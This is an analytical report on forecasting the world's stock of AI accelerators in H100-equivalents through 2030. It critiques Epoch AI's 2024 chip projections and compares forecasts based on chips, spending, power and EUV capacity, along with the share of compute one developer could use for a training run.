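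The model capped output based on wafer supply, but output rarely reached the cap. Even if output doubled every year, the industry would need only about 191 million dies. Epoch AI noted that the wafer limit had no significant effect by 2030.

### Why the ranges don't multiply

Multiplying the low ends of all the inputs together, and then all the high ends, would give a much wider range than Epoch AI's. The wafer estimate shows this to a smaller degree. Over six years, 100,000 wafers a month growing at 5% a year add up to 8.2 million, and 330,000 growing at 20% add up to 39 million. The published range is narrower, 10 million to 37 million, because the starting rate and the growth rate are unlikely to both be very low or both be very high.

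For inputs that multiply, it helps to count doublings. A fourfold range is two doublings wide. Independent ranges measured this way combine like the independent errors in the makers' counts, so two fourfold ranges give:

**√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 doublings, or about sevenfold**

Multiplying the ranges together would have given a sixteenfold range. The same method shows which inputs most affected the number of chips in one run. Epoch AI's central estimate was that chip performance improves by 44% a year, and the range of 30 to 60% below is only an illustration. The starting figure is Epoch AI's estimate of the world stock at the beginning of 2024.

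| Input | Range | Spread from this input alone | Spread left if this input were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in GPU output | 30–100% | 9.6-fold | 7-fold |
| One developer's share of chips | 10–40% | 4-fold | 14-fold |
| Yearly improvement in chip performance | 30–60% | 3-fold | 16-fold |
| Starting number of chips | 1.5–3.5 million H100e | 2.3-fold | 18-fold |

Multiplying the four spreads gives about 270-fold. Combining them in doublings gives 20-fold, which matches the published range, though the match depends partly on the illustrative figure for chip performance. Without that input, the result is 16-fold.

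Growth in GPU output matters most because it compounds. In the first year, output would be 1.95 million dies at 30% annual growth and 3 million at 100%. By 2030, the faster rate would give 13 times as many dies per year. Chip performance also compounds, but its range is narrower. The other inputs are applied only once.

The range for the size of the training run, 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP, is wider, at 50-fold, because it also depends on how long the run lasts, which Epoch AI put at two to nine months. Epoch AI also linked some inputs, so that a simulation that drew a high value for one would tend to draw a high value for the other. One of these links looks wrong. Epoch AI's table gives a correlation of +0.5 between the length of a run and growth in GPU output, on the grounds that developers would train for longer if chips were scarce. But chips are scarce when output grows slowly, so the correlation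 should be negative.

By the method above, and ignoring the other links, the spread in run size is about 46-fold with a correlation of +0.5 and 16-fold with −0.5. The published range is 50-fold, which suggests that the model used a positive correlation. If so, the range for run size is probably too wide. This wouldn't affect the range of 20 million to 400 million chips, which doesn't depend on the length of the run.

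These are also 80% intervals, while Epoch AI's later counts use 90% intervals. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve when measured in doublings, a 90% interval for the same projection would be wider, running from about 13 million to 610 million H100e.

### Two different figures of 100 million

The number 100 million appears twice in Epoch AI's chip section, with different meanings.

Continuing the fourfold trend would take a run of 2e29 FLOP, which would need about 16 million H100e working for six months at 40% of peak speed. Epoch AI rounded this up to almost 20 million and assumed that one lab could get at most about 20% of the world's production, so the world would need to produce close to 100 million.

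The other is the median projection of what factories could supply to a single run. In this case, one developer trains one model on all 100 million H100e, and the run reaches 9e29 FLOP. That is 9e21 FLOP per chip, which would take an H100 about 130 days at 40% of its peak speed.

The world stock implied by the median projection is much larger than 100 million. If one developer has 20% of the world's chips and uses 80% of those for training, the stock is:

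**100 million ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 625 million H100e**

In its appendix, Epoch AI gives a single training run a larger fraction of the stock. It estimates that the company with the most chips would have about 33% of the world's stock and use 80% of its share for training, or 26% of the total. That implies a world stock of 385 million H100e. The appendix's full range of 16 to 40% implies 250 million to 625 million.

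A forecaster who mistook the 100 million for the world's stock would therefore understate the median projection by a factor of four to six. The current stock of about 43 million H100e would also appear to be almost half of the 2030 projection, when it is between 7 and 11% of it.

The 80% share for training is slightly uncertain. Epoch AI assumed that a lab divides its computing power equally between training and inference in 2029, then quadruples the amount for training in 2030 and keeps the amount for inference the same. Training would then use four times as much as inference, or 80% of the total. But Epoch AI also describes inference as a quarter of the 2030 total, which would leave 75% for training. The difference changes the implied world stock by less than 7%.

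### If every advanced wafer went to GPUs

Epoch AI also calculated an upper bound, in which TSMC would make only GPUs on its 5-nanometre and more advanced production lines from 2024 to 2030. Training runs could then reach 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP. Phones and laptops would get no advanced chips from TSMC, and packaging and memory suppliers would have to keep up with a huge increase in GPU dies.

In the main projection, GPUs used about 20% of these wafers, so the upper bound has about five times as many GPUs. For the training run, the low end of the range rises tenfold and the high end only fourfold, probably because the fastest-growth scenarios were already using a large part of the wafers.

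A similar takeover happened on a smaller scale in 2023, when Apple used about 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre production. Epoch AI thought Nvidia might be able to outbid Apple and others for wafers because AI chips are so profitable, but it left that possibility out of its main projection.

The upper bound is only as reliable as the estimate of growth in wafer production. Epoch AI noted that TSMC's investment rose about 15% a year from 2014 to 2023, and its wafer capacity about 8%. If investment grew 50% a year, in line with expected sales of AI servers, the same ratio would give about 27% more capacity a year. But the model allowed for at most 20%, and wafer production has since grown much faster than that.

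### How the assumptions have turned out

Most of the assumptions can now be compared with later estimates:

| Input | Assumption in 2024 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock at the start of 2024 | 1.5–3.5 million H100e | 1.6 million H100e |
| H100s sold in 2024 | 1.5–2 million | 2.7 million, including H200s |
| Yearly growth in GPU dies | 30–100% | about 100% in 2025 and 65% in 2026, for Nvidia |
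| Yearly growth in leading-edge wafers | 5–20% | 53% in 2025 |
| Share of those wafers used for AI accelerators | about 20% | about 11% in 2024 and 2025 |

The figures in the first two rows are sums of the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's sales dataset. They aren't perfectly comparable with the 2024 assumptions, because Epoch AI measured the starting stock by 16-bit speed and now uses 8-bit speed. The dataset also leaves out chips sold before 2022, so the true stock at the start of 2024 was somewhat higher than 1.6 million H100e.

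Whether GPU output has grown as fast as expected depends on what you count. In Epoch AI's dataset, Nvidia shipped about 25% more chips in the first three quarters of 2025 than in the same period of 2024, which is below the projected range. But the number of dies roughly doubled, because each Blackwell package holds two, and the computing power rose by a factor of 2.9.

Epoch AI projected the number of dies, and noted in a footnote that the number of chips might grow more slowly if makers put several dies in a package. Measured in dies, output grew at the very top of the projected range. In 2026 dies and chips grew at closer rates. Nvidia shipped a little over 60% more chips in the quarter to October than a year earlier, and about 65% more dies if each Rubin also holds two.

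Nvidia's computing power per die rose by about 45% between the two periods, close to the assumed 44%, although a Blackwell die is only about 1.25 times as fast as an H100. Much of the remaining gain came from Nvidia selling proportionally fewer H20s, which have about 0.15 H100e each and made up nearly a quarter of its chips in the first three quarters of 2024.

This suggests that the 2024 model may have counted some speed gains twice. Its 44% trend describes whole GPUs, which can become faster by including more dies. If the model applied that trend to each die, it counted the gain from an extra die once as a faster chip and again as another die. The B200 package, for instance, is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, but most of that increase comes from its second die.

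For the industry as a whole, the projected growth rate has matched actual growth well. The assumed increases in dies and performance together imply that the computing power sold each year would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold, and the actual rate since 2024 has been about 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Rubin ships in large numbers. Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, still expected exponential growth to continue through the decade, but named a chip shortage as one of the most credible reasons it might not.

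Epoch AI correctly predicted which parts of the supply chain would limit production. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by high-bandwidth memory. But packaging has grown faster than expected. TSMC's reported capacity figures imply average growth of close to 100% a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, the top of the range Epoch AI had used.

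The wafer forecast was much too low. Epoch AI's central estimate of 2.2 million leading-edge wafers for 2024 matches its later figure, but it estimates that TSMC made about 3.4 million in 2025. That is an increase of 53%, and the model had allowed for 20% at most. Epoch AI calculated the 2025 figure by dividing TSMC's revenue by a fixed price for each type of wafer, so any increase in prices would make it too high. If average prices rose by 10%, the true growth was about 40%, still twice the assumed maximum.

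Accelerators used a smaller share of the wafers than expected, which nearly cancels out the underestimate of wafer production. The 2024 assumptions imply that the world would make about 2.5 million wafers in 2025 and that 20% of them, or 490,000, would go to GPUs. Epoch AI now estimates that the world made 3.8 million that year, and the 11% used for accelerators comes to about 420,000. The 20% was meant for the whole period to 2030, so it could still turn out to be right. Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a more serious limit as Rubin moves to the 3-nanometre generation, where AI chips will use a larger share of the supply.

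The assumption that a lab would use 80% of its chips for training looks high so far. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and the research half includes experiments as well as the training of finished models.

The world's stock is already about 43 million H100e, much larger than the 2024 assumptions seem to imply. With 60% growth in dies, the simplified calculation gives about 15 million by the end of 2026, including the chips that existed at the start of 2024. Even with output doubling every year and the highest starting stock, it gives about 22 million.

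The gap comes mostly from the starting point, since the actual growth rate was within the projected range. The simplified calculation begins with 1.5 million H100s in 2024, but the world added about 5 million H100e that year. Nvidia sold more H100s than expected, and the rest of the difference came from the first Blackwells, Google's TPUs and other makers' chips. Epoch AI's full model may have started from a higher figure, but a forecaster who took the H100 sales forecasts as the industry's total output would have started at less than a third of the actual figure.

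## How much does the starting figure change the forecast for 2030?

An anchor is the observed figure that a forecast starts from, and it sets the level from which growth begins. It usually comes from the same data as the growth rate, so the period the data covers also affects how fast the forecast grows. The anchor's unit matters too, because measures such as chips, H100e and gigawatts grow at different rates. An error in the starting level changes the 2030 figure by the same proportion, while an error in the growth rate compounds every year.

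### A worked example

Suppose companies had bought 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, 10 million of them during that year. If yearly sales then grow by a constant factor g, the stock at the end of 2030 is:

**20 million + 10 million × (g + g² + g³ + g⁴ + g⁵)**

| Yearly growth in sales | Stock in 2030 | Same, starting 1.5 times lower | Same, starting 1.5 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 220 million | 150 million | 330 million |
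| 2 | 640 million | 430 million | 960 million |
| 2.5 | 1.6 billion | 1.1 billion | 2.4 billion |
| 3.3 | 5.6 billion | 3.7 billion | 8.4 billion |

The 2030 forecast varies 26-fold across the growth rates, but only 2.25-fold between the two starting levels in each row. At 2.5-fold growth, a starting figure 1.5 times too high raises the forecast as much as using a growth rate of 2.74 instead.

An error in the starting figure can also be measured by how far it shifts the forecast date of a milestone. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they rise by half in about five months, so a 1.5-fold error shifts the date by about five months. If sales grow only 1.5-fold a year, the same error shifts it by a year. The competing counts for 2023 differed almost sixfold, which would have shifted it by nearly two years at the faster growth rate.

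Nearly all of this effect comes from the sales figure. At 2.5-fold growth, raising the starting stock to 30 million while keeping sales at 10 million would increase the 2030 forecast by less than 1%. Raising sales to 13 million would increase it from 1.6 billion to 2.1 billion. The higher sales figure is probably closer to the truth, because Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025.

The example's total is still close to the current stock. If sales of 10 million grew 2.5-fold, the total would reach 45 million H100e by the end of 2026, and the estimate for early December is 43 million. That estimate implies sales of about 25 million this year, which is 2.5 times the example's 10 million but only about 1.9 times the more likely 13 million.

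If the forecast instead starts from a stock of 45 million and annual sales of 25 million, the 2030 stock is 350 million if sales grow 1.5-fold a year, 800 million at 2-fold, 1.6 billion at 2.5-fold and 4.3 billion at 3.3-fold. The highest forecast is now 12 times the lowest, down from 26 times, because there is one less year of growth to guess.

### How the starting date changes the rate

Epoch AI got its rate of 3.3 by fitting a constant yearly multiple to quarterly sales since 2022. In the example, the ends of the 90% interval, 2.7 and 4.1, give 2.3 billion and 15 billion H100e by 2030, so statistical uncertainty in the fit alone produces a nearly sevenfold range.

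The growth rate wasn't constant over that period. In Epoch AI's January 2026 dataset, quarterly sales rose from about 90,000 H100e at the end of 2022 to 530,000 a year later and 1.9 million a year after that. Sales grew nearly sixfold in the first year and about 3.6-fold in the second. A fit that starts in 2022 averages the faster early growth with the slower growth that followed.

Epoch AI's October 2026 fit starts in 2024, which leaves out the 2023 surge, and gives growth of 2.5 times a year. The later start cuts the example's 2030 stock from 5.6 billion to 1.6 billion H100e. An earlier fit, which covered only Nvidia's installed chips since 2019, gave 2.3 times a year, which would put the 2030 stock at 1.1 billion. Extending the sixfold growth of 2023 would give 93 billion, more than ten for every person on Earth.

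The later starting date is better for a forecast. Much of the growth in 2023 came from many new customers buying at once, and makers could meet that demand by taking over factory capacity that other products had used. AI chips now fill most of the packaging and memory lines, so makers can't do that again. Even 2.5 may be too high, given the rough estimate of 1.9 for 2026. But growth may pick up again once Rubin ships in large numbers.

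The growth rate also depends on which makers the data includes. Epoch AI's figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024, so the total jumps that year partly because three companies were added. Epoch AI expects this to have a minimal effect on growth because these makers accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024. But in its own table, they account for about 25% of the H100e sold in the first quarter of 2024. Without Amazon, AMD and Huawei account for 13%.

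The 14 complete quarters in the dataset fit a constant growth rate of about 3.9x a year for all makers and 3.6x for Nvidia and Google alone. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of 1.6. Including the incomplete quarters at either end lowers the all-maker rate to about 3.4x, close to Epoch AI's published 3.3x, so its fit may have included them.

### Chips, computing power and gigawatts

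At the end of 2025, the world's stock of AI accelerators was almost the same number whether counted in chips or in H100e, so a forecaster could easily apply the wrong growth rate to it. Nvidia's chip shipments have recently grown about 1.6-fold a year, while the industry's sales in H100e have grown about 2.5-fold. Applying the H100e rate to a chip count for five years would overstate chip sales in the fifth year by a factor of about nine.

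The same problem arises with capacity for agentic inference. If it kept growing at its recent rate of 4.6-fold a year, it would grow about 960-fold by the end of 2030. At 2.6-fold a year, the growth rate of peak 8-bit computing power, it would grow 74-fold. The higher rate is a poor guide to the next four years because the jump that produced it is unlikely to repeat.

A figure in FLOP per second can be misread, because the number of H100e it represents depends on the numerical precision assumed. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that Nvidia's chips alone will supply 2.6e23 FLOP per second by 2030. That is 260 million H100e at the H100's 16-bit speed of 1e15 FLOP per second, but 130 million at its 8-bit speed of 2e15. The 16-bit reading fits better, because working backwards at 2.3-fold annual growth gives about 4 million H100e five years earlier, close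 to the 4.7 million that Epoch AI's sales dataset lists for Nvidia by the end of 2024.

### Forecasts that start from chip counts

The most detailed forecast based on chip counts is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems quickly automate AI research. It estimated that the world had 10 million H100e in March 2025 and would have 100 million by the end of 2027. It attributed the growth to two yearly increases, with chips doing 1.35 times as much work per unit of silicon and factories making 1.65 times as much silicon.

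Dean reached the second number by looking at each stage of production. He expected packaging and memory capacity to double every year, then reduced that by a factor of 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. He thought logic wafers wouldn't limit output before 2028, since AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023.

His forecast has held up well so far. He expected 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026, compared with current estimates of 20 million and about 45 million. His power figures were less accurate. He put AI data centres at 15 gigawatts in 2025, about half the AI Index's estimate, although the Index assumes that every chip sold was running at full power.

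Dean expects wafer supply to limit production after 2027, cutting growth in silicon output from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, sales in H100e would then grow about 1.7-fold a year. With sales starting from the 60 million H100e he expects in 2027, the stock would reach about 660 million by the end of 2030.

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI argues that forecasters should assume recent growth will continue unless they can identify something that would stop it. Its best argument is that AI companies' revenue had been growing about threefold a year. If that continued, revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, which would justify the investment. At 2.3-fold annual growth, Nvidia's total would rise from 260 million H100e at the start of 2030 to about 600 million by the end of the year. If Nvidia still had two thirds of the world's computing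 power, the world total would be about 900 million H100e.

That projection started too low. At 2.3-fold growth from 4 million, Nvidia's stock would have reached about 14 million H100e by mid-2026. The estimate for that date is about 21 million, or about 50% more than projected.

### Forecasts that start from spending

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) starts from the cost of the largest training systems. The system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 had about 24,000 A100s. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, giving it about 160 times as much computing power. Computing power would therefore grow 3.55-fold a year, which Nesov splits into a 2.35-fold increase in spending and a roughly 1.4-fold increase in computing power per dollar.

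At that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible. In 2030, it would cost $770 billion, which he thinks investors would pay only if AI had become far more capable by then. Once spending stops growing, computing power would increase only through the 1.4-fold improvement, so repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

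Nesov's argument is about single systems but can be extended to the whole industry. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have been increasing capital spending by about 70% a year. If each dollar also bought 1.4 times as many H100e each year, sales in H100e would grow about 2.4-fold a year. If that growth lasted through 2028 and spending then stayed flat, the world would have about 720 million H100e at the end of 2030. If spending stayed flat from 2027, it would have about 290 million.

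Readers who replied to Nesov mostly agreed that growth would slow, but some expected a milder slowdown. One pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins would probably shrink if buyers stopped increasing their budgets, which could make data centres 30 to 60% cheaper. Nesov answered that this would save only about 2.8 of the 22 years. That answer is good for a forecast to 2050 but weaker for 2030, because a 60% price cut would let the same budget buy 2.5 times as many chips. Another reply used chip production instead of budgets to estimate a later growth rate of about 1.56. Using that rate after 2028 gives about 810 million H100e.

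Epoch AI gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. Larger expansions take longer, and investors want to see returns from one before paying for the next. A company can rent a few hundred GPUs almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A large data centre takes one to three years, and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds about a year to the time an expansion takes.

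When Epoch AI made the argument, OpenAI had about $15 billion of computing power and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With longer delays, it would get there around 2035, growing about 1.5-fold a year. If spending growth across the industry slowed in the same proportion, from 1.7-fold to about 1.2-fold a year, the world would have about 450 million H100e in 2030.

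The size of the delay is uncertain. In the same article, Epoch AI estimates it at around a year per tenfold increase in one place and eight months in another, and acknowledges that it could be only four months. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. The slowdown hasn't yet appeared at the largest companies. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the longest delays apply to new factories, and few of the chips sold so far have depended on those.

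### Forecasts that start from power

Forecasts in gigawatts also require an assumption about how much power each H100e will use in 2030. Today the figure is 1.5 kilowatts, based on about 30 gigawatts for 20 million H100e. New chips need much less power per H100e. A TPU v7 uses slightly more than a kilowatt, including its share of other equipment, and has the computing power of 2.3 H100s. Half a kilowatt per H100e is therefore a reasonable average for 2030, when recent chips will make up most of the stock.

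Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects that AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts by 2031. If "by 2031" means the start of that year, 370 gigawatts corresponds to about 740 million H100e. The forecast draws heavily on work by the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027* and had earlier projected 435 gigawatts by 2030. According to a draft of Europe 2031's page, the AI Futures Project has since lowered its estimate to 300 gigawatts. Dean's forecast also comes from the AI Futures Project, so the agreement between these projections is weak evidence that they are right.

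Europe 2031 forecasts that yearly growth will slow from 3.4-fold historically to 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031. The 3.4 figure looks like Epoch AI's early growth estimate, which was in H100 equivalents (H100e), a measure of computing power. If so, part of the slowdown comes only from switching units to power use, which grows more slowly than computing power as chips become more efficient.

The conversion from gigawatts to H100e matters as much as the forecast. The figure of half a kilowatt per H100e is based on power use per H100e falling by about 20% a year. *AI in 2030* forecasts that computing capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year and AI's energy demand 1.6-fold, which implies that power use per H100e will fall by about 30% a year. At that rate, the average would be about a quarter of a kilowatt in 2030, and 370 gigawatts would run 1.5 billion H100e.

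Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) shows how much a low starting figure can exaggerate growth. The firm expects a 66-fold increase, but from only 2.3 gigawatts, which is little more than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. It must be using a much narrower definition of AI capacity. Compared with Europe 2031's 30 gigawatts, 150 gigawatts is a fivefold increase. That capacity would run about 300 million H100e at half a kilowatt each. Applying the 66-fold increase to the 31 million H100e that existed in mid-2026 would give 2 billion.

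### Forecasts that start from factories

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projected that power would limit AI training before chip production did. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, argued in March 2026 that chip production would become the tighter limit by 2028 or 2029, constrained by the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. These machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

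Patel estimated that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 2 million passes through an EUV machine, counting both logic and memory wafers. One machine can process about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time, which comes to roughly 590,000 passes a year. Making a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines.

The world had 250 to 300 EUV machines, and ASML could make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030. That adds up to about 700 machines by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Patel doubts that ASML could expand much faster, because it depends on a few specialised suppliers, such as Carl Zeiss for the optics, that haven't tried to grow quickly and would need years to do so.

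This is a limit on yearly production, so it doesn't convert directly into a stock. Europe 2031 extended Patel's estimate and calculated that EUV machines could support 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI chips between 2026 and 2031 if half of their capacity went to AI. That is about 780 to 860 million H100e at half a kilowatt each. The limit could be higher, since Patel deliberately ignored improvements in the machines, and newer ones are more than twice as capable as the early ones.

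In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt look at a different constraint, the supply of skilled workers, and conclude that manufacturing capacity is unlikely to provide more than 1e36 FLOP in total by 2034. This limit doesn't affect forecasts for 2030. An H100 running all year at its peak 8-bit speed performs about 6e22 FLOP. Even if sales grew 3.3-fold a year, all the world's accelerators would perform only about 3e32 FLOP from 2026 to 2030, three thousand times less than the limit. The same growth would leave the total about 25 times below the limit in 2034. Negele and colleagues consider a large expansion of chip production plausible.

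### Will growth hold?

Converted to H100e, the forecasts are closer together than their starting figures suggest:

| Forecast | Starting figure | Stock at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, extended from 2027 | chips | 660 million |
| *AI in 2030*, scaled up from Nvidia | chips | 900 million |
| Nesov's argument, spending flat from 2029 | spending | 720 million |
| Nesov's argument, spending flat from 2027 | spending | 290 million |
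| Longer lead times | spending | 450 million |
| Europe 2031 | power | 740 million |
| Structure Research | power | 300 million |
| Patel's limit, half of EUV capacity | factories | 780–860 million |

None of these figures is comparable with the range of 20 million to 400 million from 2024, which was for a single training run. All of them are well below the 1.6 billion that comes from extending Epoch AI's latest growth rate. To see whether that rate could last, it helps to work out what each rate would require in 2030. The spending column starts from the $1 trillion a year that Epoch AI expects AI investment to approach in 2026 and assumes that each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power every year:

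| Yearly growth in sales | H100e sold in 2030 | AI investment in 2030 | Power needed by that year's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 76 million | $1.3 trillion | 38 GW |
| 2 | 320 million | $4.2 trillion | 160 GW |
| 2.5 | 980 million | $10 trillion | 490 GW |
| 3.3 | 3.9 billion | $31 trillion | 1,960 GW |

Growth of 3.3-fold would cost nearly as much as the American economy produces today and require almost ten times the chips that could be made with the EUV machines Patel expects. Growth of 2.5-fold is possible but would require almost a tenth of the world's current output. Even at a quarter of a kilowatt per H100e, that year's chips would need about 245 gigawatts, so ASML would have to improve its machines or build more of them than Patel expects. Twofold growth would need most of the world's EUV machines if chips still used half a kilowatt per H100e, but less than half of them at a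 quarter of a kilowatt.

Companies could run short of money before they run short of machines. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They can borrow or raise money from investors, but their spending can't keep growing 70% a year for long unless their income grows quickly too. Construction plans show some signs of caution. Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) reports that companies added 25 gigawatts of planned data centres in the United States in the last quarter of 2025, down from 49 gigawatts in the previous quarter. That is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, because the previous quarter's figure was exceptionally high and companies don't build everything they plan.

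Demand is the best reason to expect fast growth to continue. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. If AI companies can keep earning that much more from each expansion, lenders have a reason to finance the next one. Nesov said his forecast of a slowdown depends on AI not becoming this profitable. Automating AI research could also speed up growth, though it couldn't quickly produce more EUV machines.

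Sales will probably more than double again in 2027, because much of the factory capacity and many of the orders are already in place. If shipments rise by the 64.5% that DIGITIMES expects and the average chip becomes 1.4 times as powerful, sales will rise about 2.3-fold to 58 million H100e, close to the 60 million that Dean forecast in 2025. The stock would then be slightly over 100 million H100e at the end of 2027. If sales grew 1.5-fold a year after that, the stock would reach about 520 million by the end of 2030. If they grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 1.5 billion.

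## How much of the stock could one developer use for training?

No developer can train a model on the whole world's stock. Some chips are still waiting to be installed, most of the others serve somebody else, and every developer needs part of its own share to run its products and try out ideas. The size of one training run is therefore a long product:

**FLOP = world stock in H100e × share running × developer's share × share of the developer's chips on the run × H100's peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × length of the run**

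An H100's peak is about 2e15 8-bit operations per second. Every other input is an estimate.

### How many chips are running

Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts running between half a quarter and two quarters after its sale, most likely after one quarter, but says it lacks detailed evidence for this. At the current pace, makers will have sold about 45 million H100e by the end of 2026. If the delay is one quarter, the 38 million sold by the end of September (84% of the total) will be running by then. If it is two quarters, 31 million (69%) will be.

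The delay varies. In early 2025, overheating in Nvidia's first Blackwell racks kept many of them idle for months after cloud companies received them. Epoch AI argues that a lasting problem of this kind would eventually reduce sales, because buyers would stop ordering chips they couldn't install.

Applying one typical delay to every chip can also misstate how much of the stock is running. Suppose two thirds of chips wait a year, the rest start immediately, and the stock grows 2.6-fold a year. Then 59% of the stock is running, but assuming a one-year wait for every chip would give 38%.

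Data-centre tracking can't yet show how long chips take to start running after they are sold. The sites that Epoch AI tracks hold less than half of the world's AI computing power, which is too little to compare running chips with sold chips. Even at well-documented sites, start dates are uncertain by a few months, which is as long as the delay itself. At Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, Epoch AI believes that the first 110,000 Blackwells were running by October 2025 and another 110,000 by April 2026, but it gives a one in three chance that some of the second group had started by New Year.

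By July 2026, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) had found about 100,000 Blackwell chips running in Nvidia's combined CPU-and-GPU systems, 309,000 being installed and 1.66 million only announced, so under 5% were running. That percentage is easy to misuse because buyers hadn't yet received most of the announced chips, and the index covers only a small fraction of the roughly 6 million Blackwells that Nvidia had sold by then. The index also listed 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 as still being installed, although Epoch AI had estimated that 220,000 were running there three months earlier.

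Announcements come much longer before operation than sales do. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These companies don't publish full lists of their chips, so Epoch AI divides its estimates of chip sales among them.

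Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that large cloud providers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, then splits that half using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, which is about 21% of data-centre revenue. Epoch AI also checks the shares against capital spending. It raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11% to about 13%, because at 11% Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing budget, which seemed unlikely. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums all go to the companies that designed them.

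The combined share of the five is more reliable than the split between them, because Nvidia's statements limit the total. For example, Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Hopper chips in 2024, but Meta had said in January that it planned to buy 340,000.

Ownership is also a poor guide to who trains models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none by this measure. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, shares them with cloud customers, search and advertising.

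### Who uses them

Epoch AI published estimates of use in September 2026. The last column below divides them by the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the end of 2025:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, 2025 | Share of running chips, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
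| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 million | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five developers used about 38%. If chips take two quarters to start running, only 12 million H100e were running, and the five developers' share rises to about 47%. It would be 51% if the estimates of their usage stayed the same, but the estimates for DeepMind and Meta are based on the chips their parent companies own, so a longer delay lowers those too.

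The five grew about 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. OpenAI's growth is the best established, because it disclosed its power capacity for three years running. The others rest on weaker evidence:

- **Anthropic:** The estimate starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure that OpenAI gave its own investors about its rival. Anthropic's reported spending on computing was only 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, while 1.4 gigawatts is 74% of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them.
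- **DeepMind:** Epoch AI assumes that 69% of Google's chips were running and that half of those served Google Cloud. It guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall.
- **Meta:** About half of the company's running chips are assigned to its AI lab. The rest mostly recommend posts and advertisements.

A developer can rent chips from another developer instead of buying them. In May 2026, SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 site, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic.

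### How much goes to one training run

Anthropic leaned slightly more towards research in 2025 than OpenAI, whose split between research and inference was even. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion that year on computing for research and development, which includes training, and $2.7 billion on inference, or about 60 to 40.

Anthropic has since disclosed more in its IPO filing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went on serving customers, and at least 66% on training, research and its own use of its models, up from about 52% a year earlier even as revenue rose 14-fold. Anthropic also said that it couldn't meet all the demand for its models, so it might have spent more on serving customers if it had had more chips.

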